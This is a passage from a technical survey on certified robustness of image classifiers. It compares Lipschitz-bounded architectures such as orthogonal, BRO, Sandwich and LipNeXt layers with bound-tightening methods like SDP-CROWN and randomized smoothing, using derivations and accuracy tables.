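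LiST uses T during training instead. It constrains the product rather than penalizing it, and after each epoch it divides the limit on the product by T. The limit therefore falls when the network is overconfident (T above 1) and rises when it is underconfident. The limit settled near 34.7 on CIFAR-10, 25.0 on CIFAR-100 and 14.7 on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, runs with starting limits from 0.01 to 10 ended within 3% of one another.

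The network is a ResNet-18 with 18 orthogonal layers, each scaled by the 18th root of the limit. It is deeper than any of the penalized networks above, which have at most ten layers and no skip connections or normalization. Depth matters because a small excess in the bound at each layer compounds. GloRo's ratio of 1.4 on CIFAR-10 comes from a network with eight layers, which is an excess of about 5% per layer. At that rate, fifty layers would give a ratio of about 10.

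Chiron and colleagues don't report a lower bound, so we don't know how tight LiST's product is. There are two reasons to suspect it is somewhat loose. LiST's residual blocks take a weighted average of the branch and the skip path, which can shrink changes that the product counts at full size. LiST also certifies only 34.5% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.14, while 43.3% stay correctly classified under a strong attack of size 0.5.

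Networks trained with fixed limits show a larger discrepancy. Raising the limit from 4 to 128 lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.14 from 62.1% to 0.8%, but accuracy under the larger attack fell only from 51.8% to 32.8%. The networks evidently did not become 32 times more sensitive near the test images. Either they were much steeper somewhere else, or the product became looser as the limit rose. Only a search for the steepest slope could help distinguish these explanations.

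## Which architectures make the product bound tight by construction?

If every linear layer is orthogonal and every activation preserves the length of small changes, the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant both equal 1, whatever the weights. This guarantee holds for networks that keep a constant width or only get narrower, but it can fail when a network widens and then narrows, as most image classifiers do.

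### Why orthogonal layers leave no gap

A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I. It then preserves the length of every vector, because ‖Wv‖² = vᵀWᵀWv = ‖v‖². The product of two orthogonal matrices A and B is also orthogonal, because (AB)ᵀAB = BᵀAᵀAB = BᵀB = I.

MaxMin sorts values in pairs, so it either leaves a pair unchanged or swaps its two numbers. Its Jacobian is therefore a permutation matrix, which is orthogonal, except at ties, where there may be no derivative. The absolute value also has an orthogonal Jacobian away from zero, because its slope there is 1 or −1. ReLU's Jacobian is not orthogonal wherever a neuron is off, because that neuron's slope is 0.

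The chain rule gives the Jacobian of a network with such activations as

J(x) = W_L · P_{L−1}(x) · W_{L−1} ⋯ P₁(x) · W₁,

where P_k(x) is the Jacobian of activation layer k. If every factor is orthogonal, so is J(x), and its norm is 1 wherever it exists. The true constant is the largest of these norms, so it is 1. Each layer also has norm 1, so the product is 1 at any depth.

One direction that keeps its full length at one input would be enough for the bound to be tight, but here every direction does so at every input. However, length is guaranteed to be preserved only for small changes. The absolute value maps 3 and −3 to the same output, although they are 6 apart.

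### When the width changes

A matrix with fewer rows than columns cannot preserve every vector, but its rows can be perpendicular and have length 1, so that WWᵀ = I. In a network whose layers only narrow or keep their width, this gives

J(x)J(x)ᵀ = W_L P_{L−1} ⋯ P₁W₁W₁ᵀP₁ᵀ ⋯ P_{L−1}ᵀW_Lᵀ = I,

because W₁W₁ᵀ in the middle is the identity, then P₁P₁ᵀ is, and so on outwards. All the singular values of J(x) are 1 and the product is exact. The network ignores some input directions, but for every output direction g there is an input direction, J(x)ᵀg, that reaches it at full length.

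A widening layer can have perpendicular columns of length 1, so that WᵀW = I, and it then preserves the length of every input vector. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes narrowing as the step that can lose length, whereas Li and colleagues say this of widening. Both descriptions are correct because Lai and colleagues follow inputs forwards, while Li and colleagues follow gradients backwards.

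Whether the product bound is tight in a MaxMin network can depend on the output weights. In a network with one input x and two hidden neurons with weights (1, −1)/√2, the hidden values after MaxMin are |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. If the output weights are (1, −1)/√2, the network computes |x| and the product is exactly 1, while a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs a product of at least 2 to compute the same function. If the output weights are (1, 1)/√2, the product is still 1, but the output is always 0, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0.

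More generally, suppose a network widens from n inputs to m neurons and then narrows to p outputs. Changes to the input reach only an n-dimensional subspace of the widest layer, and the outputs respond only to a p-dimensional one. If n + p is larger than m, the two subspaces must share a direction and the product bound is exact, but otherwise the subspaces may be perpendicular.

| Widths | Is the product always exact? |
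|---|---|
| 100 → 100 → 100 | Yes |
| 100 → 50 → 10 | Yes |
| 100 → 10 → 100 | Yes |
| 10 → 15 → 10 | Yes |
| 10 → 100 → 10 | No |

Image classifiers are usually like the last row. Li and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network first turns 3 colour channels into 32, expanding the image from 3,072 numbers to 32,768. If the direction later layers respond to were random, only about 31% of its length would lie in the subspace the image can reach, and the bound would be about three times too large. Training can align that direction with the subspace. In Anil and colleagues' MNIST experiment, described earlier, nearly all the Jacobian's singular values were within 10% of the certified bound.

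### Pooling and the final layer

Pooling also narrows the network, so it should act like a matrix with orthonormal rows. Ordinary average pooling has too small a norm. With a 4 × 4 window, it multiplies each of 16 inputs by 1/16, which gives a norm of ¼, so counting the layer as 1-Lipschitz makes the bound four times too large. Multiplying the average by 4 corrects the norm. Max pooling also works if the windows don't overlap, because each output then copies a different input.

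Lai and colleagues use the Euclidean length of each window in their ImageNet network. The gradient of this length is the window divided by its length, which is a unit vector unless the window is all zeros. Li and colleagues move the four pixels of each 2 × 2 block into four separate channels, which loses nothing because it only rearranges the numbers. The next convolution can then reduce the number of channels.

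Orthonormal rows in the last layer also make the √2 in the certified radius exact. If the network never widens, J(x)J(x)ᵀ = I at almost every input, so the gradients of any two class scores are perpendicular unit vectors, and the gradient of the difference between the scores has length √2.

A layer with 1,000 classes needs at least 1,000 features for its rows to be orthonormal. An alternative is to set each row's length to 1 without making the rows perpendicular. The layer's norm can then exceed 1, so the certificate has to use the distance between the two rows being compared.

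### Three formulas for an orthogonal matrix

An ordinary gradient step would not keep a weight matrix orthogonal, so most methods train an unconstrained matrix and compute the orthogonal weight matrix from it.

The Cayley transform and the matrix exponential both start from a skew-symmetric matrix A, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. Any square matrix minus its own transpose has this property. The Cayley transform is

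Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The transpose of Q is (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), and these factors commute with those of Q, so QᵀQ = I. In two dimensions, Q is a rotation, and the one free number in A sets the angle. The transform requires a matrix inverse and cannot produce a matrix with eigenvalue −1, such as a half-turn of the plane.

The exponential of A, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + ⋯, is orthogonal because its transpose, the exponential of −A, is also its inverse. Skew Orthogonal Convolution (SOC) applies this series to convolutions but stops after a few terms, so the result is only approximately orthogonal. For an A of norm 1, stopping after the fifth power can give a norm of 1.0009, so the layer is not quite 1-Lipschitz.

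Lai and colleagues' block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer avoids the approximation. From a tall matrix V with n independent columns, it computes

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects onto the span of V's columns, so P² = P and (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P = I. Since W = I − 2P is also symmetric, it is orthogonal. It reverses every vector in that span and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged. Computing W requires inverting the n × n matrix VᵀV, which is small when V is narrow, and this saves computation. One such layer can't represent a quarter-turn, because the matrix of a quarter-turn is not symmetric. Lai and colleagues accept this limit and report that deep networks of BRO layers do as well as those with other orthogonal layers.

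### Orthogonal convolutions

Making the reshaped kernel matrix orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal, because the convolution's windows overlap. *LipSSD* (2026), an object detector built from 1-Lipschitz layers, orthogonalizes reshaped kernels and then applies a correction factor to keep each layer 1-Lipschitz. The aim is to keep all the singular values near 1, because small ones weaken gradients during training. But Li and colleagues found that training a network with this kind of layer pushed many of the convolution's singular values towards 0.

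BCOP starts from kernels that cover two neighbouring pixels. Let P be an orthogonal projection of the channels onto some subspace. The kernel (P, I − P) leaves one part of the signal in place and shifts the perpendicular part by one pixel. This preserves the signal's norm, so the convolution is orthogonal. Composing such steps horizontally and vertically gives larger orthogonal kernels, though not all of them.

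Gradient training is also difficult because small steps can't move between separate families of orthogonal kernels. Even in one dimension, the orthogonal kernels of width 3 with 64 channels form 258 such families. Li and colleagues proved that doubling the number of channels lets a single family represent every kernel of their form.

Zero padding also restricts which convolution kernels can be orthogonal. Each output's weights must form a vector of length 1. At the image's edge, part of the kernel multiplies only padding, so the remaining weights must have length 1 on their own, which forces the weights over the padding to be zero. The same argument at the other edges leaves only the kernel's central pixel nonzero. Li and colleagues therefore let the image wrap around.

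If the convolution wraps around at the edges, one can also take a Fourier transform and apply the Cayley or BRO formula to a small matrix at each frequency. Lai and colleagues first add a border of zeros and crop it afterward, which can slightly reduce the norm but never increases it.

Li and colleagues tested how steep networks with different types of convolution become when their Lipschitz bound is 1. They trained the networks to separate real images from generated ones. The table shows the difference between the average outputs for the two sets.

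| Convolution | MaxMin | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | 7.39 | 7.06 |
| Orthogonal reshaped kernel, corrected | 8.95 | 7.82 |
| BCOP | 9.91 | 8.28 |

The best combination is the one in which both the convolutions and the activations preserve gradient length.

### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) removes both the convolutions and the unconstrained matrices. Its optimizer updates each orthogonal weight matrix X directly, by converting the gradient into a small skew-symmetric matrix Δ and replacing X with X · exp(Δ). Both factors are orthogonal, so the new matrix is too.

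Because the steps are small, a few terms of the exponential's power series are enough, and an update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. For the smallest steps, LipNeXt uses I + Δ + Δ²/2. This approximation can stretch a vector by at most about two parts in ten million per update, or 0.02% over a thousand updates. At the end of each epoch, the optimizer replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix, which removes the accumulated error.

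To combine information from neighbouring pixels, LipNeXt shifts some channels by one pixel up, down, left or right. By default, a quarter of the channels move. Each block computes

σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b),

where X now stands for the image features, S is the shift, R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix channels, and p is a learned pattern that marks position. The activation σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. The shift wraps around at the edges, so every step preserves the length of small changes.

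Hu and colleagues justify the shift with a theorem. If a single-channel convolution with wraparound preserves length, its kernel must have a single nonzero entry, 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and perhaps change its sign. This is true for a 3 × 3 kernel on any image at least five pixels wide, but not in general, although they state it that way. On a three-pixel signal, for example, the kernel (⅔, ⅔, −⅓) also preserves length.

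The restriction applies only to convolutions that treat each channel separately. BCOP kernels mix channels and can do more than shift an image. LipNeXt recovers some of this flexibility by applying R before the shift and Rᵀ after it, so that different blocks can shift different combinations of channels.

### What orthogonality costs

In Li and colleagues' 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, a training step took 0.138 seconds with BCOP and 0.041 seconds with ordinary convolutions. In *Orthogonium*, a software library of 1-Lipschitz layers, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) report that a more general version of BCOP takes at most 13% longer than ordinary convolutions on ImageNet. Building a kernel takes the same amount of computation regardless of batch size or image size, so its share of the total shrinks as batches and images get larger.

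Fourier methods need a matrix for every frequency, which takes a lot of memory. When Lai and colleagues tried different layers in the same architecture, they could fit 12 BRO layers but only 6 Cayley layers or 2 layers of LOT, which computes a matrix square root at each frequency.

LipNeXt avoids these matrices and trains in 16-bit arithmetic. On eight H100 GPUs, a version with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch, compared with 10.5 minutes for a BRO network with 86 million parameters.

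After training, one can usually store the finished orthogonal weights and run the network almost as fast as an ordinary one. Brau and colleagues name SOC as an exception because it recomputes its series for every input, but Boissin and colleagues' version stores the result. Fourier layers still need to transform every input.

These guarantees also depend on correct code and sufficiently precise arithmetic. Boissin and colleagues found that a published version of the Householder activation, which is supposed to preserve gradient length, lacked a factor of 1/√2, so its Lipschitz constant was √2 instead of 1. With twenty such layers, the true constant could be 1,024 times the certified one. Brau and colleagues caution that because LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic, its bound depends on rounding throughout the training and certification software.

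### Almost-orthogonal layers

Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal layers need neither an inverse nor an iterative method. They divide each column vᵢ of an unconstrained matrix V by

√(Σⱼ |vᵢ · vⱼ|).

If the columns are perpendicular, this divides each by its length, making them orthonormal. Otherwise, it shrinks them further to allow for their overlap. To see that the result never has norm above 1, let D be the diagonal matrix of the sums under the square root. In each row of D − VᵀV, the diagonal entry equals the sum of the absolute values of the others. A symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalues, so ‖Vx‖² ≤ xᵀDx for every x, which gives ‖VD^(−1/2)‖ ≤ 1.

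The rescaled matrix can have a norm well below 1. For a random 1,000 × 1,000 Gaussian matrix, the overlaps add up to about 25 times a column's squared length, so the norm after rescaling is about 0.39. A stack of twenty such layers has a bound of 1 but a true constant below 10⁻⁸. Training has to remove this looseness. Both Hu and colleagues and Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, note that the layers become nearly orthogonal during training.

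### Sandwich layers

Wang and Manchester take a different approach and put the activation between two matrices that share a constraint. For an activation σ with slopes between 0 and 1, their Sandwich layer computes

√2 AᵀΨ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), where AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive learned numbers, and an extended Cayley transform produces A and B. If D is the diagonal matrix of activation slopes, the layer's Jacobian is 2AᵀDB, because Ψ cancels. Write Q for the matrix with A and B side by side. The constraint says that Q has orthonormal rows, so the eigenvalues of QᵀDQ lie between 0 and 1. For any unit vectors u and v, stacked as (u, v),

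4uᵀAᵀDBv = (u, v)ᵀQᵀDQ(u, v) − (u, −v)ᵀQᵀDQ(u, −v) ≤ 2 − 0.

The Jacobian norm is therefore at most 1.

In a stack of these layers, the weight matrix between two activations combines the end of one layer with the start of the next:

W_k = 2Ψ_k⁻¹ B_k A_{k−1}ᵀ Ψ_{k−1}.

The norm of W_k can exceed 1 because of the factor of 2 and the diagonal matrices, which rescale neurons. The network is still 1-Lipschitz, because a large B in one layer requires a small A in the same layer. Multiplying the bounds of the Sandwich layers gives this guarantee, but multiplying the norms of the W_k does not account for the constraint between A and B.

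Wang and Manchester proved that this form includes exactly the networks for which LipSDP-Neuron certifies the chosen bound. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) fits a bound of 1, although its two weight matrices each have norm √2. Sandwich networks also inherit LipSDP's weaknesses. With one hidden layer of ReLUs and a bound of 1, a Sandwich network can't compute x on the whole real line. Different neurons produce the slope far to the left and far to the right, and LipSDP's bound must cover the case where all of them are on at once. The network can compute x on a bounded interval, because a bias can keep one neuron on throughout.

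To measure tightness, Wang and Manchester trained networks with one input and one output to fit a square wave. Steeper slopes fit the wave's jumps better, so training pushes the network toward the steepest slope the bound allows. The table gives the certified bound divided by the steepest slope they found by gradient search. The looseness factor is at most this value, because the search may have missed a steeper point. SLL is the SDP-based residual layer described earlier.

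| Layer | Bound of 1 | Bound of 5 | Bound of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost-orthogonal | 1.30 | 2.21 | 2.09 |
| Orthogonal | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| SLL | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.47 |
| Sandwich | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.06 |

In the Sandwich network with a Lipschitz bound of 1, the spectral norms of the weight matrices multiply to about 65.9, so the ordinary product bound would be about 66 times too large.

The orthogonal network's result is consistent with the proof above because the network met neither condition that guarantees an exact product. It used ReLU, and it widened from 1 input to 128 neurons before narrowing to 1 output. Each orthogonal layer reached at least 99% of its own bound, and nearly all the looseness came from how the layers combined. The experiment did not include an orthogonal network with MaxMin.

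Sandwich layers take somewhat longer to train than orthogonal layers. In Wang and Manchester's CIFAR-100 experiments, the largest network of each type had 48 million parameters, and an epoch took 78 seconds with Sandwich layers and 55 seconds with orthogonal layers.

### Steepness near a given input

The product bound can equal the global Lipschitz constant even if the network is that steep in only one region and much flatter elsewhere. For example, a network that widens x to (x, 0), applies MaxMin and keeps only the larger number computes ReLU(x). Both of its linear layers have orthonormal rows or columns, and the product bound of 1 is exact. But the slope is 0 at every negative input, so a local bound there could be 0.

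In an orthogonal network that never widens, local bounds can't improve on the product bound, because every score difference has a slope of √2 almost everywhere. The certified radius can still be smaller than the true one when the slope changes direction. Suppose a two-class network answers "yes" whenever the score |x| + ½ is positive. The score has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. At x = 3, the certified radius is 3.5, but the score is always positive, so no perturbation changes the answer.

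The certificate equals the true distance to the decision boundary only if the score falls at the maximum rate the Lipschitz bound allows along the entire shortest path to the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe classifiers designed to meet this condition, whose score near the boundary equals the signed distance to it.

Li and colleagues' orthogonal network certified 56.4% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, while 86.4% stayed correctly classified under a standard attack of that size. The attack may have missed some adversarial examples. The network also widens in its first layer, so its scores may change more slowly near many images than the bound allows, and their slope may change before they reach the decision boundary.

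## Which certifies more: a tight architecture or a standard network with a better bound?

For perturbations measured by Euclidean length, tight architectures certify far more than standard networks with better bounds. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt is provably correct on 73.2% of test images at radius 36/255 (about 0.14). An attack of that size leaves a small ordinary network correct on only 32.5%, so no bound could certify more than that for the ordinary network. A better bound can add many percentage points to certified accuracy once training has made the network fairly flat. The ranking can change when a perturbation may alter every pixel slightly.

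### What a better bound can change

An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is the true constant times the looseness factor. A better bound computed after training can reduce only the looseness factor, while training and architecture can reduce both. Brau and colleagues similarly point out that a better estimate does not push the decision boundary away from the images.

Leino and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network shows how far a better global bound can help. Its product bound was 54,000, and the steepest slope they found in the difference between two scores was 140. If the top score leads by 10, the product bound certifies a radius of 10/54,000, or about 0.0002. Even a perfect global bound could certify at most 10/140, or about 0.07, which is almost 400 times larger but still about 22 times smaller than 1.58, a common test radius for MNIST.

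Larger networks can be just as fragile. For one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues found that the top score of a ResNet-56 leads by 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 eliminates the lead. The lead therefore shrinks at an average rate of about 146 per unit of distance. No valid certificate for this image can exceed 0.07, whether it uses a global or local bound. A 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of 0.24 around the same image.

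Attacks give a similar upper limit on certified accuracy for a whole test set, because an image can't be certified if an attack can change its predicted class. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) lists the accuracy of ordinary networks under a standard gradient attack. The last column of the table gives the certified accuracy of a network trained for certification, using the paper's own network for MNIST and LipNeXt for the other two datasets.

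| Dataset and radius | Ordinary network: clean accuracy | Ordinary network: under attack | Trained for certification: certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | 99.0% | 45.4% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.14 | 87.5% | 32.5% | 73.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 0.14 | 35.9% | 19.4% | 35.0% |

The ordinary networks are much smaller than LipNeXt, so size explains some of the difference in the last two rows. The MNIST networks have the same number of layers, and the tight architecture's certified accuracy is still well above the ordinary network's ceiling.

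### Scores on CIFAR-10

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with LiResNet, which is trained with a penalty on its Lipschitz bound, and with BRONet, Lai and colleagues' network of orthogonal BRO layers. None of the networks in this table was trained on additional images.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
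| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| Almost-orthogonal layers | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |

The best network depends on the radius. Networks with almost-orthogonal layers certify the most images at 108/255, but their accuracy on unperturbed images (clean accuracy) is about 10 percentage points lower than that of the other networks. The larger LipNeXt certifies more images than the smaller one at 36/255 but fewer at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset and add images from a generative model to counter it. With those images, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reaches 92.7% clean accuracy and certifies 81.7% of images at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

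More training data raises certified accuracy, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%.

The type of layer made little difference to certified accuracy when Lai and colleagues compared seven ways of controlling the Lipschitz constant. They trained networks of 59 to 83 million parameters, all with generated images, and certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. The network with a penalized bound reached 78.1%, almost the same as the best orthogonal network. In this comparison, making the layer-by-layer product exact by construction gained almost nothing over penalizing the bound during training.

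### Scores on ImageNet

Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet model for each radius, so each LipNeXt in the table has two clean accuracies. A radius of 1 is about seven times 36/255.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean / certified at 36/255 | Clean / certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
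| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

The largest LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters as a BRONet trained with generated images, yet its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 is only half a point higher. Its gain at radius 1 is much larger, but the only comparison there is with a LiResNet of 51 million parameters, so the effects of design and size are hard to separate.

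Size helps LipNeXt. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer network four times wider raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 32 to 64 layers added only 0.7 points, and doubling it again to 128 added nothing.

### Better bounds on lightly regularized networks

In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best case for using a better bound. They retrained all their networks to have a small product bound, because otherwise there would have been little to certify, then compared several methods on the same weights.

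SDP-CROWN improves bound propagation, which replaces each activation layer with linear upper and lower bounds. Ordinary bound propagation derives those bounds for a box around the Euclidean ball, and with n inputs the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. SDP-CROWN derives them for the ball itself. For −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the ball of radius 1 around zero, for example, both methods use a lower bound of the form −½x₁ − ½x₂ + h, where h is −1 for the box and −0.71 for the ball. SDP-CROWN can tighten the bound by a factor of up to √n, and it adds only one parameter per layer.

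The table shows certified accuracy on 200 test images. The bound propagation column gives the best result from four existing versions, and the last column gives accuracy under an attack, which is an upper limit on certified accuracy.

| Network and radius | Product | LipSDP | Bound propagation | SDP-CROWN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 29% | 30.5% | 41% | 32.5% | 54% |
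| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.3 | 77.5% | 78.5% | 19.5% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, 24/255 | 33% | 33.5% | 18% | 43.5% | 52.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B, 24/255 | 33% | – | 3% | 49.5% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, 8/255 | 47.5% | – | 6% | 63.5% | 72.5% |

LipSDP, the best global method here, adds at most 2 points to the product bound, perhaps because training had already removed most of the looseness that a global method can remove. SDP-CROWN adds up to 16.5 points because it analyses the region around each image, where the network may be much flatter than at its steepest point. A full semidefinite relaxation did even better on the fully connected MNIST network, certifying 53%, but it was too slow for the other networks.

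The largest network has 65,000 neurons and 2.5 million parameters. It classifies 72.5% of images correctly under attacks of size 8/255, slightly fewer than LipNeXt certifies at 36/255. Even a perfect verifier would therefore not bring this network level with LipNeXt, although LipNeXt is much larger, with 256 million parameters.

### Better bounds during training

Training can also use a better bound, so that the optimizer reduces that bound instead of the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. Fazlyab and colleagues did this with LipLT, which splits off the linear part of each activation. They rewarded a large certified radius for each correctly classified image and computed a separate Lipschitz constant for every pair of classes.

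On an MNIST network, the average Lipschitz bound for a pair of classes was 64 with LipLT and 266 with the layer-by-layer product. At radius 1.58, LipLT certified 63.4% of test images, while the product certified barely 1%. The product stayed loose because training did not directly penalize it.

LipLT does not consistently beat a network trained with the product. GloRo, which puts the product into the loss, certified 62.8% on MNIST with MaxMin activations, almost the same as LipLT. Fazlyab and colleagues certified more than GloRo on CIFAR-10 (64.2% against 58.4%) but less on Tiny ImageNet (18.0% against 22.4%), where their clean accuracy was also more than 11 points lower. Their loss function differs from GloRo's too, so the bound may not be responsible for either difference.

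Semidefinite programs are harder to use in training. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) alternates between taking gradient steps on the weights and solving a semidefinite program that enforces the bound. Solving the program takes time that grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons makes it about eight times slower.

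To handle larger networks, the LipSDP program is split into one condition per layer. The problem for layer k is to find the smallest τ for which τI − W_kᵀW_k has no negative eigenvalues, which is ‖W_k‖², the square of the layer's spectral norm. Multiplying the square roots of these values gives the ordinary product bound, so the split removes the information about alignment between layers that made LipSDP better than that bound.

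### A penalized product against semidefinite layers

In the MNIST experiment with ten target bounds described earlier, Kuang and colleagues compared their two kinds of penalized networks with four ReLU designs whose layers get their guarantees from semidefinite conditions: Sandwich, convex potential, SLL and almost-orthogonal layers. The classifiers had two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

The table gives the training loss for five of the targets. It omits SLL and almost-orthogonal layers because they never had the lowest loss.

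| Target bound | Convex potential | Sandwich | Penalty, ReLU | Penalty, sine and cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 16.7 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 21.5 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 46.4 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

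The penalized network with sine and cosine activations had the lowest loss at seven of the ten targets, and convex potential layers had the lowest at the three tightest. The penalized ReLU network never had the lowest loss, though it beat all four semidefinite designs at the three loosest targets. At the tightest target, its loss was 11 times that of convex potential layers. Much of the sine and cosine network's success therefore comes from its activation.

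These differences in loss correspond to much smaller differences in certified radius. When one wrong class dominates, a gap of m between the top two scores gives a loss of about e^(−m), so a loss 2.5 times lower means a gap only 0.9 larger. At a target of 100, that raises the gap from about 17.7 to 18.6 and the certified radius on a typical training image by about 5%. By the same rough conversion, the sine and cosine network's radius is 1% to 12% larger than the best semidefinite layer's at the seven targets where its loss is lower. The tightest targets give the largest radii, about 0.57 at a target of 10 compared with 0.13 at 100, and convex potential layers do best at those tight targets.

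In a second experiment, networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 compressed each MNIST image to d numbers and reconstructed it. Each network could learn a linear change of coordinates for measuring distance, so its Euclidean Lipschitz constant could exceed 1. The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), the best possible linear method. The table shows the mean squared error per pixel on the training images, in thousandths.

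| Method | d = 8 | d = 32 | d = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 37.87 | 17.24 | 4.29 |
| Convex potential | 37.87 | 17.25 | 4.27 |
| Sandwich | 42.01 | 19.10 | 7.77 |
| MaxMin | 37.87 | 17.24 | 4.27 |
| Penalty, ReLU | 37.87 | 19.09 | 6.02 |
| Penalty, sine and cosine | 33.37 | 13.28 | 3.38 |

Only the sine and cosine network was clearly better than PCA, by 12% to 24% across the five values of d tested. MaxMin also preserves the length of small changes but gained nothing, so this property cannot fully explain the improvement.

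Both experiments use one easy dataset and small classifiers with about 100,000 weights or fewer. The largest LipNeXt has roughly 20,000 times as many. Neither experiment reports certified accuracy. The experiments show that a penalized product can compete with semidefinite layers, but nobody has shown that the sine and cosine network would keep its advantage on ImageNet.

### The cost of a certificate

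When a network's global bound is known, certifying an image takes one forward pass to compute its scores. Methods that examine the region around each image take far longer. The times below come from Chiu and colleagues' experiments on a single V100 graphics processor, except the typical range for randomized smoothing, which comes from Hu and colleagues.

| Method | Network | Computed once | For each image |
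|---|---|---|---|
| Product | CIFAR-10, 65,000 neurons | 1.2 seconds | One forward pass |
| LipSDP, two layers at a time | CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 1.2 hours | One forward pass |
| SDP-CROWN | CIFAR-10, 65,000 neurons | – | 73 seconds |
| Bound propagation with branch and bound | CIFAR-10, 65,000 neurons | – | 289 seconds |
| Randomized smoothing | Any | – | Thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes |

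At 73 seconds per image, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take more than eight days. That may be acceptable for a one-time audit, but it is too slow to certify each answer as a system gives it.

Tight architectures shift the computation to training. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt takes 17.8 minutes per ImageNet epoch on eight H100 GPUs, and every new application requires training another constrained network.

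### What constrained networks give up

The constraint lowers clean accuracy. Without generated images, LipNeXt reaches 85.0% on CIFAR-10, about 10 points below the ordinary ResNet-18 in the batch normalization experiments. On ImageNet, its best model reaches 57.0%, while the standard transformer in the LipsFormer comparison reaches 82.7%. Training for the larger radius lowers clean accuracy by another 16 points. The constraint may not be worth the lost accuracy in an application that rarely faces deliberate attacks.

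One also cannot simply convert an existing model to a tight architecture. Its weights were trained without the Lipschitz constraint, and its architecture may not have a constrained counterpart that works as well. Many models now in use are transformers, but Brau and colleagues know of none with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Randomized smoothing offers a way to keep the existing model. It adds Gaussian noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top two classes get shares p and q of the answers, the certified radius is

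(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p) − Ψ⁻¹(q)),

where Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64.

As Brau and colleagues explain, smoothing also provides a Lipschitz certificate. Applying Ψ⁻¹ to each smoothed class probability gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however steep the original model is. Smoothing replaces the original function with a flatter one, which a better bound on the original model can't do. The model must still recognise noisy images, and some versions first remove the noise with a diffusion model. Because the shares are estimated from random samples, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, usually below 0.1%.

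*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches for Euclidean perturbations.

### When every pixel can change

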